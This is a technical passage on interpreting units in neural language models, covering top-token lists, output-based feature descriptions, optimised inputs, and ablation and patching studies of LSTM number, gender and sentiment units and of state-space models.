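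The sign of a unit's activation can be arbitrary. Radford and colleagues trained a large LSTM language model on Amazon reviews and found one well-known unit that strongly predicted whether a review was favourable. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) retrained the model in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* and found a similar unit with the opposite sign, as Nvidia had in an earlier reproduction. A list of the unit's highest activations would presumably show praise in one network and complaints in another.

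The name "sentiment neuron" also exaggerates the unit's importance. On one set of film reviews, a classifier that used only this unit was 88.5 per cent accurate. A classifier that used every other unit was 91.9 per cent accurate, and most classifiers that used 100 randomly chosen units were also more accurate than the one that used only the sentiment neuron. These figures measure how well a classifier can predict sentiment from different units, but they don't show which units the language model uses.

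The classifiers used the cell state after the last word of each review. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every test review reduced the accuracy of the classifier that used all units from 91.8 to 52.2 per cent. When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged the cell state over the whole review instead, accuracy with the added word was 89.1 per cent. An analyst who ranks whole reviews by their final state may therefore learn mostly about how the reviews end.

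Listing the tokens with the lowest values as well as the highest catches large negative activations. The lowest values can also be more informative for gates, even though gates are never negative. For example, a list of the highest values of the invented unit's forget gate would miss the subject and the verb. The gate is at 1 for most words and drops to 0 at those two, the only points where the cell's content changes.

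### What the unit promotes

The descriptions so far cover only what activates a unit, which can be quite different from how the unit affects the model's predictions. The invented unit responds to plural nouns but makes plural verbs more probable. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez found the same ambiguity in their word unit, which could have been marking the ends of words or predicting spaces.

For a unit in an LSTM's top layer, the direct effect is easy to calculate. Each unit adds its hidden state times a word-specific weight to each word's score. Suppose the invented unit has a weight of 1.5 for "are" and −0.5 for "is". With a hidden state of 0.72, it raises the score of "are" relative to "is" by 0.72 × 2 = 1.44, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 4.2. The analyst can read these weights from the output matrix without running the model on any text.

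*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) introduces two methods of this kind for transformers and applies them to single neurons and sparse-autoencoder features.

*VocabProj* applies the model's usual rescaling to the feature's direction, then multiplies it by the output matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A language model then writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

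*TokenChange* runs the model on 32 random texts, once normally and once with the feature fixed at a high value. It averages the change in each token's score over all positions. The language model then describes the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two tests to compare these methods with descriptions based on top examples. In the input test, a language model reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the average activation is higher for the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model being studied continues an opening such as "I think", then do the same with two random features. A judge model picks which of the three sets of texts fits the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

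Descriptions from top examples usually did better than output-based ones on the input test but worse on the output test. The differences were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three methods generally worked best. The input test is fairly lenient, because a description can pass with only a slight difference in activation. The researchers call their output test noisy.

They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41 per cent of cases the descriptions were similar, and in 23 per cent the output-based one was a more general version of the other. In another 23 per cent they covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together. For example, one feature was active for competition in business and finance and promoted words about war, which probably leads to phrases such as "trade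 war" and "bidding war". The remaining 13 per cent had no clear relation. Requiring both descriptions to pass probably excluded some of the worst disagreements.

Sometimes a neuron's output explains a puzzling list of its maximally activating tokens. Neo and colleagues selected neurons whose output weights closely matched the vector of one token. One neuron that promotes "number" was active before that word in both "debuted at number one" and "passport number", contexts that otherwise have little in common.

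Output-based descriptions are also limited to what the model's vocabulary can express, so they work poorly for a unit that tracks position. VocabProj was also worse in early layers, whose features affect the output through many later steps of computation. In an LSTM, changing the invented unit's cell at "near" has no effect on the next prediction if the output gate is closed, but it can change the verb predicted four words later. A version of TokenChange for LSTMs would therefore have to measure later predictions as well as the next one.

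### Inputs that no corpus contains

A corpus contains a tiny fraction of possible texts, so the text in it that most activates a neuron may activate it far less than some other text would. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, searched for inputs that activate a recurrent model's neurons more strongly. They trained two GRU networks with shared word vectors on 566,435 image captions, one as a language model and the other to predict features of the image.

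Gradient methods normally need inputs that can change smoothly, and words can't. Poerner and colleagues therefore started with a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each of five positions. They used gradients to adjust the distributions toward higher activation, adding random noise and gradually concentrating each distribution on one word, until they had a sequence of five real words. On average, these sequences produced significantly higher activations than the best sequences in the captions, in the hidden and output layers of both networks.

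These examples are from the language model's output layer, where each unit is the score for one word. The odd spellings come from the model's vocabulary.

| Unit | Best sequence in the captions | Activation | Optimised sequence | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "race" | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |
| "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 |
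| "left" | a giraffe looks to its | 10.64 | fest stares stares to their | 13.22 |

The optimised sequence for "race" includes both motorcycles and horses, which rarely appear in the same caption. Poerner and colleagues conclude that corpus search had revealed only part of what activates the unit. But the comparison shows only the best sequence from the captions, and a longer list might also have included a motorcycle race.

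"Under an" remained after the optimisation for "umbrella", which suggests that these function words matter to the model. In the network that predicted image features, the best captions contained function words but the optimised sequences rarely did, so those words had apparently been in the list only because captions are grammatical.

Thompson and colleagues developed a method for larger models that can also keep the text fairly natural. It maximises

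activation − λ × average surprisal of the prompt

where λ sets how much unnatural text counts against a prompt. The program works on eight values of λ at once, so the analyst can choose among prompts from almost ordinary to gibberish. For the "example" neuron, it found strong triggers such as the misspelling "exmaple" and the combination "ie for example". Even among prompts about as predictable as ordinary text, some activated the neuron more than the best examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

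The search doesn't always succeed. In 60 runs from different starting points, the highest activation for this neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Thompson and colleagues looked for fairly natural prompts that matched random directions in the model's internal vectors, and found that scanning 100 million tokens of text did slightly better than optimisation.

An input that activates a neuron more strongly isn't necessarily more informative. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) optimised input vectors that didn't have to match any word. These vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best single word. But their cosine similarity to the nearest real word averaged only 0.12, lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". Baeumel and colleagues argue that explanations based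 on words therefore miss most of what a neuron encodes. Alternatively, most of this activation range may never matter, because BERT never receives such vectors in normal use.

The gap can't be as large for an LSTM's hidden state, which always lies between −1 and 1. If ordinary text already brings a unit to 0.9, no artificial input can raise it much further. For these units, optimised inputs are more useful for finding different kinds of text that activate the same unit.

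The tokens that a unit promotes or suppresses can also help when the unit seems never to be active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from these tokens for 1,850 sparse-autoencoder features with no known activating text. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the features in the residual stream and 9 per cent of those in another part of the network. In most successful cases, a start marker and a single token were enough.

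### Using the lists as hypotheses

Top-token lists are still useful because they suggest ideas with little computing, whereas each optimisation run on a single neuron took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds. But a description based on such a list is still a hypothesis and shouldn't be treated as a result.

The simplest test is to predict the unit's activations on new text from the description alone, then compare the predictions with the real values. For the invented unit, the real cell states over "the keys near the old door are" are 0, then 0.9 five times, then 0. The description "plural nouns" predicts a high value only at "keys", so its correlation with the real values is 0.26. The description "from a plural subject until its verb" predicts all seven values correctly, for a correlation of 1. Both descriptions are right about "keys", so checking only that word wouldn't distinguish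 them.

OpenAI researchers gave GPT-4 the five excerpts that most strongly activated a GPT-2 neuron and had it write a description of the neuron. They tested the description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on five to ten new excerpts. Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models for the two steps, because a single model can make the same mistake about a concept in both and still get a high score.

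Neo and colleagues used a similar test for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. GPT-4 described when a head activates a particular neuron, then predicted whether the head would do so in new prompts. The average score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, so most of the descriptions had little predictive value. The new prompts also strongly activated the neuron, so the test didn't cover the rest of its range.

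Analysts should therefore predict the unit's activation on ordinary text from several corpora, including at many positions where the description implies that the unit is inactive. Even then, a perfect score would show only that the analyst can tell when the unit is active. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero would have no effect on the model's predictions, even if an analyst could predict its activation at every token.

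## Testing what a unit does by removing it and tracing its connections

An analyst who can predict when a unit is active still has to test whether it affects the network's predictions. The direct test is to ablate the unit, fixing its activation at zero, and see which predictions get worse. Removing almost any part of a network may do some harm, so the analyst compares the harm from removing this unit with the harm from removing each of the others. To test a group of ten units, the analyst compares the effect of removing it with the effect of removing many random groups of ten.

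A large drop in performance after removing a unit shows that the unit matters, but not how it works. The analyst next runs the model on sentences that share one structure, such as "the boy near the car greets", and averages the unit's gates and cell state at each word position. These averages show when the unit stores and releases a value. Finally, the analyst reads the unit's outgoing weights to see which words it makes more probable, and its incoming weights to see which other units control its gates.

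### Two units that carry number

Lakretz and colleagues followed this procedure with the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues, which has 1,300 units in two layers. They generated sentences from small pools of words, 600 for each combination of structure and grammatical number, and removed the units one at a time. Removing unit 776 or unit 988, both in the second layer, had by far the largest effect. The table gives the percentage of correct verb forms, and a dash means accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent.

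| Text before the verb | Full network | Without 988 | Without 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | 54.0 | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | 82.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | – | 63.7 |
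| the boys near Pat | 68.9 | – | 39.9 |
| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | – | 79.2 |

Unit 988 matters only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones. When an attractor separates the subject from the verb, removing the relevant unit usually brings the network close to chance (50 per cent). With 600 sentences, the sampling error is about 2 points, so picking the two worst results out of 1,300 can't explain drops of 33 and 44 points.

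The controlled sentences were necessary for finding both units. On the natural sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, but removing unit 988, the singular unit, made little difference.

Each unit matters for only one grammatical number because of its gates. The input gate of unit 988 opens at a singular subject but not at a plural one, so after "the boys" the unit's cell contains little for ablation to remove. Unit 776 does the reverse. Each unit holds its number until just before the verb, largely as in the storage scheme that Lakretz and colleagues described.

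The one exception to this scheme is that the input gate doesn't close completely until two words after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay helps with compound nouns such as "the boy scouts", in which the second noun determines the number.

Unit 988's outgoing weights also fit a role in choosing between singular and plural verbs. The unit stores "singular" as a negative value, and its weights to singular verbs are negative too, so the product is positive and raises those verbs' scores. The researchers checked two arbitrary units for comparison, and their weights didn't separate singular from plural verbs in this way.

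### Ten units that follow the latest noun

Removing either number unit did little harm when the verb came directly after its subject, or after one or two adverbs. Lakretz and colleagues therefore checked whether other units also encoded number. They trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from the cell states of all the other units at the subject, then tested it at each later word in sentences with an attractor. They scored it by the area under the curve, which is 1 for perfect classification, 0.5 for chance and 0 for a classifier that is always wrong.

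The score stayed fairly high up to the second "the" in "the boy near the cars", then fell to about zero at "cars". A score of zero means the classifier was predicting the attractor's number. Classifiers trained on the two number units remained accurate throughout.

Ten second-layer units had outgoing weights that separated singular from plural verbs, and their activity switched whenever a new noun arrived. Removing all ten hurt performance on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units, which the researchers did 1,000 times with different groups. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), a follow-up study, attributes the earlier ablation results to the short-range units, which can handle "The boy gracefully smiles" on their own. Removing a long-range unit therefore affects only long-distance agreement. The study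 also describes long-range number units in an Italian LSTM.

The network therefore combines two methods. Ten units follow the shallow rule "match the latest noun", while two others, the long-range units, store the subject's number. All twelve contribute to the same verb scores, so the shallow rule can sometimes outweigh the long-range units. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units almost always favoured the correct form, even when the network as a whole chose the wrong one. They made this observation informally and left the interaction between the two methods for later work.

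### How another unit controls the gates

The number units' gates need information about the current position in the sentence's structure to store a subject's number for the right length of time. Lakretz and colleagues looked for this information by predicting syntactic depth, the number of phrases that have begun but aren't yet complete. In "ten really ecstatic cousins", the depths are 1, 2, 3 and 3. Depth tends to increase with a word's position in the sentence, so they selected 4,033 positions across which the two were unrelated.

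A linear model that predicted depth from the hidden states of all units explained 85 per cent of the variation in depth in held-out sentences (R² = 0.85). Running the same test on an untrained LSTM would show how much of this comes just from having recent words in the state.

The researchers then picked out the units with unusually large weights in the linear model. Such weights are hard to interpret when units are correlated, so the researchers also removed these units as a group. This hurt agreement across an attractor more than removing random groups of the same size did, with p-values from below 0.001 to 0.052 in five tests.

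Unit 1150 stands out from the rest of the group because its activity rises from the subject to the main verb and then drops sharply. This happens even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them, so the drop isn't simply a response to the first verb after the subject.

Its connections show how it could control the number units. A forget gate's value is

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w × h₁₁₅₀ + r)))

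where h₁₁₅₀ is the hidden state of unit 1150, w is the weight of its connection to the gate, and r is the sum of all other inputs. If r is 0 and the first term is 4, the gate is at 0.98 and keeps nearly everything. The same formula applies to the input gate, where a first term of −4 gives 0.02 and keeps nearly everything out.

The actual weights have the expected signs and are exceptionally large. The weights from unit 1150 to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average, and the weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. While unit 1150 is positive, it makes the number units tend to hold their values, and when it turns negative at the end of the dependency, it makes them tend to clear their cells and store new values.

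This is the most complete account of a grammatical mechanism in an LSTM, but two parts of it need more testing. When the researchers removed units one at a time, removing 1150 didn't have the exceptional effect of removing 776 or 988, so other inputs to the gates must be able to partly make up for its loss. Recording the number units' gates with 1150 removed would show how much. The results of the ablation tests also rule out "match the latest noun" as a full explanation, but they can't rule out "match the first noun", because the subject is the first noun in every sentence the researchers generated for those tests. Testing that rule would need sentences such as "Near the cars the boy greets".

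### How long earlier words affect each unit

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, studied the same LSTM without choosing a grammatical property in advance. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* and replaced the text before ", and" with random passages from the novel. The words after that point stayed the same, so any difference in a unit's activation on those words had to come from the earlier text. A unit's timescale is roughly the number of words it takes for this difference to fall by half.

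In the second layer, about 70 per cent of the units had timescales under 3 words and about 13 per cent over 7. Unit 1150 had a timescale of about 7 words. The number units had timescales of only about 3 words, although they can hold a number for longer, probably because ", and" often introduces a new subject, whose number replaces the old one. Timescale therefore measures how soon a unit's content usually changes, which can be much sooner than the unit's gates require. When the researchers replaced ", and" with a full stop, most timescales fell to nearly zero.

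Units with longer timescales tended to have a greater number of strong connections to other units' gates (r = 0.31), and unit 1150 had the most. Chien and colleagues used the connections to pick out nine "controller" units, which are densely connected to each other, and ten "integrator" units, which have long timescales but more typical connections. Removing the controllers lowered the probability of the actual next word more than removing random units did. Removing the integrators lowered it less than removing random units did, except at the last word of a sentence, where the drop was slightly larger than for random units.

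The method helps find units that nobody has yet explained, but the division into controllers and integrators may not apply to all recurrent models. The researchers found no integrators in a GRU or in one of Hahn and Baroni's character LSTMs. They also did not find the link between timescale and connections in the GRU or in an LSTM with 100 units per layer.

### Gender units in eight French networks

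Lakretz and colleagues report that their main findings held in networks with other random seeds and settings. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) compare networks more fully, for French gender, in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*. They trained eight LSTMs of the same size on French Wikipedia and removed each unit in turn. The networks differed in their initial random weights or in the arrangement of the output layer. One test sentence was "la robe avec le sac est bleue" (the dress with the bag is blue), where "bleue" must agree with the feminine "robe", not the masculine "sac".

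Every network had a few units that mattered far more than the rest. Removing one of these units reduced accuracy by more than 40 per cent in some sentences with an attractor of the other gender. The paper's abstract reports one to five such units per network, but its list shows one to three. The count depends on the threshold. The researchers highlighted any unit whose removal caused a drop more than three standard deviations from the average. Among 1,300 normally distributed values, one or two would pass this threshold by chance, but chance can't explain the drops to nearly 50 per cent.

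The list contains 14 units, and no two networks share a unit number. All eight networks have a few units that carry gender, but a result about "unit 1098" applies to only one network.

Sukumaran and colleagues also found that the same units matter for adjectives, as in "est bleue" (is blue), and for past participles, as in "est tombée" (has fallen). This is some evidence that the model represents gender abstractly, since a French noun's gender usually can't be inferred from its meaning and the model applies that gender in more than one construction. But the two constructions are very similar, because both put the agreeing word after a form of "être". Testing whether the units also affect the choice between "il" and "elle" in the next clause would tell us more.

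Removing the gender units hurt agreement with feminine nouns much more than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues connect this to earlier work on English suggesting that an LSTM can treat one value of a grammatical feature as its default.

### Singular and masculine as defaults

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, calculated where each verb's score comes from in the same English LSTM. Their method splits every state into a part due to a chosen phrase and a part due to everything else, then carries both parts through the network's equations to the output.

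Functions such as tanh combine their inputs, so the method has to divide the result between them. It averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. For inputs of 1 and 0.5, the result is tanh(1.5) = 0.905. The input of 1 contributes 0.762 if it comes first and 0.443 if it comes second, so its share is 0.602. The other input gets the remaining 0.303.

The LSTM's gates and candidates also include constants that are learned in training and stay the same for every input. Jumelet and colleagues checked which verb form the network would choose if only certain contributions counted. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

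| Text before the verb | Full network | Subject only | Constants only | Subject without constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |

The constants almost always favour the singular form, whatever the subject is. A plural subject provides enough evidence to override them, but the network partly relies on them when the subject is singular. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that singular is the network's default.

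Word frequency doesn't explain this default. In the training text, plural verb forms were more than five times as frequent as singular ones, partly because "greet" is also the infinitive. The output layer's constants favour plural verbs on average, but those in the gates favour singular ones. Lakretz and colleagues had suggested that the network might fall back on the more frequent plural when it loses track of the subject, which would produce the opposite errors.

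The ablation results partly support the default account. If singular is the default, removing the singular unit should do little harm unless something else suggests a plural. As expected, removing it has a small effect in "the boy near the car" and a large one in "the boy near the cars", where the short-range units track the number of "cars". Removing the plural unit hurts performance even in "the boys near the cars". But in the sentences with "openly and deliberately", removing either unit has about the same effect, which a singular default doesn't predict.

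The network's default pronoun was "he", which was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in training. The network preferred "he" only 1.2 per cent of the time when a sentence mentioned two people who were clearly female, such as a bride and a nun, but 84.6 per cent of the time when the two people had stereotypically female jobs, such as a nurse and a housekeeper.

The strength of a default depends on how the method divides credit. An earlier version of the analysis always added the constants first, which gave them a larger share of the credit. In that version, the subject in "the boy near the cars" led to the right verb only 14.3 per cent of the time without the constants, compared with 60.5 per cent in the table. The direction of the result was the same in both versions.

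A masculine default would explain why removing French gender units mainly hurts feminine agreement. Sukumaran and colleagues also mention that many units might store "masculine" redundantly. Testing nouns that can have either gender could separate the two explanations. After "l'artiste est", a network with a masculine default should still prefer "content" to "contente", even though there is no masculine noun whose gender it could store.

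### The sentiment unit

The best-known unit in a language model, the sentiment unit, has much weaker support than the number units. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a one-layer variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews. A threshold on the sentiment unit's final value correctly classified 92.30 per cent of film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They took this to suggest that the unit contains almost all the sentiment information the model retains.

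This conclusion doesn't follow, because other units could contain the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this by training new classifiers without the sentiment unit. On the same collection of film reviews, their classifiers were 92.3 per cent accurate with all units, 91.8 without the sentiment unit and 91.5 with only that unit. On a set of customer reviews, the figures were 91.4, 90.7 and 88.3 per cent, in the same order.

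Most of Donnelly and Roegiest's classifiers that used 100 random units did better than one that used the sentiment unit alone, although a random set has only a 2.4 per cent chance of including that unit. Comparing 100 units with one favours the random sets, but they also found other single units that came close to the sentiment unit's accuracy.

These results concern only what a classifier can read from the units. Radford and colleagues also intervened on the model by fixing the unit at 1 or −1 at every step while it generated reviews. The published samples are mostly favourable at one value and unfavourable at the other, although some of the negative ones include praise such as "Great little item". The researchers suggest that this praise reflects the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

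The unit can evidently influence the tone of the text. But the paper doesn't count favourable and unfavourable samples or compare the effect with that of fixing other units. The values 1 and −1 are also the ends of the unit's range, so ordinary activations may have a smaller effect. One could test whether the model depends on the unit by holding it at a neutral value and checking whether the model still continues a negative review in a negative tone.

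### What ablation can miss

A small drop doesn't show that a unit is unimportant, mainly because units can be redundant. Suppose the plural verb is correct, and two units each add 1 to its lead over the singular form while the rest of the network subtracts 0.5, giving a lead of 1.5. Removing either unit reduces the lead to 0.5, so the model still chooses the plural, but removing both reduces it to −0.5, and the model chooses the singular. Removing units one at a time would therefore not reveal that either unit matters.

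Recording the scores as well as the accuracy would detect this case, because the lead falls by 1 even though the choice stays the same. Testing groups of units also helps, as it did for the ten short-range units, but the analyst needs some way of choosing the groups, because a network with 1,300 units has 844,350 possible pairs.

Ablating one component can also change how others behave. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work on transformers in which normally inactive components take over when researchers remove another component. The removed component then looks unimportant, even though the intact model relies on it.

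### Effects that the intervention creates

An ablation can also exaggerate a unit's role, because zero may be an unnatural value for it. For example, a unit might have a hidden state of 0.8 in every sentence and add 1.6 to the score of "are" relative to "is". This unit carries no information about the subject, but removing it would turn a lead of 1 for "are" in a plural sentence into a lead of 0.6 for "is". Accuracy would fall for plural subjects and, if anything, rise for singular ones, so the unit would look like a plural unit.

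Recording the activity of units 776 and 988 rules out this explanation for them, because what they store depends on the subject of the sentence. An analyst can also replace a unit's activation with its average instead of zero, which would change nothing for the imaginary unit.

In a recurrent network, the effect of removing a unit also depends on when it is removed. Fixing a unit at zero from the first word onwards changes the inputs to other units' gates at every step, so any harm to performance may have little to do with the unit storing grammatical number. Removing the unit only between the subject and the verb would be a more specific test.

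Another option is patching, in which the analyst replaces an activation with its value from a different sentence. Patching a whole component or a single unit uses values that occur naturally. Researchers also patch along a direction that combines many units. If v is the direction, with length 1, then patching from activation a into activation b gives

b′ = b + (v · a − v · b) v

Makelov and colleagues show how this can mislead. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between two sentences but has no effect on the output, while the second can change the output but is zero in both sentences. The activations are a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0), and v points equally along both coordinates. The formula gives b′ = (0, 1). The patch makes the second coordinate nonzero, so the output changes as if v carried the difference between the sentences, even though neither sentence used that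 coordinate.

They found such a case in a transformer that had to predict which of two names came next. Using an optimisation procedure, they found a direction in one layer that appeared to carry the names' positions, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that did carry the positions, which they confirmed by tracing how the model computes and uses them.

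The same problem could affect LSTM experiments that change the state along a classifier's direction, as Giulianelli and colleagues did. Working with single units avoids having to choose a direction, but two units can still cancel each other. If one adds 1 to a verb's score and the other subtracts 1, removing either changes the prediction, even though together they have no effect on it.

### Interventions on state-space models

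In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) selected 668 of the 768 components in one layer of a small Mamba model and set each to zero in turn. For 435 of them, next-token accuracy fell by at least 2 per cent. Lakretz and colleagues found two exceptional units out of 1,300, but most of the components tested here appear important, so the ablation does little to identify what any one of them does.

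Sunku Mohan and colleagues then multiplied these 435 components by 5 and another 155 by 2, and reported an average improvement of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks. In their controls on IFEval, a test of following instructions, however, amplifying the selected components left the score unchanged at 72.5 per cent. Amplifying random components lowered it to 67.0 per cent, and amplifying high-variance components lowered it to 33.5. The paper also reports a 17.5 per cent gain for Mamba on the same benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with the controls.

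*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a model needs the information that direction carries. A classifier finds one direction, but others may carry the same information. Training a new classifier after the removal can show whether any of the information is left.

The paper also patched a Mamba model that its researchers had trained on two artificial tasks. One was to tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, and the other involved nested brackets of two types. They measured the share of the lost score that the patch restored:

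r = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

Replacing the output of layer 22 at the position of the answer restored 97.5 per cent of the score on the first task and 98.4 per cent on the second. This output is therefore nearly sufficient for the answer. But only one block comes after layer 22, so the result is weak evidence of where or how the model did the computation.

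The choice of which signal to change can matter as much as the choice of component. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) studies heads (groups of channels) in Mamba-2 that respond to a marker at the beginning of the text. The researchers selected the heads by the activity of Δ, the gate that controls how strongly each token changes the recurrent state. Yet changing Δ in these heads altered the loss by at most 0.16 nats, or 0.23 bits, per token. Changing the heads' output produced most of the effect.

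Setting Δ to zero in the corresponding channels had a much larger effect in the original Mamba than in Mamba-2. In contexts with the marker, it exceeded the effect of the same intervention on random channels by 2.93 nats in the smaller model and 1.74 in the larger one. The contrast with Mamba-2 may partly reflect a weaker intervention. In the original Mamba, the researchers set all of Δ to zero, which stops the channels from writing anything new, but in Mamba-2 they removed only the part that depends on the input and left a learned constant in place.
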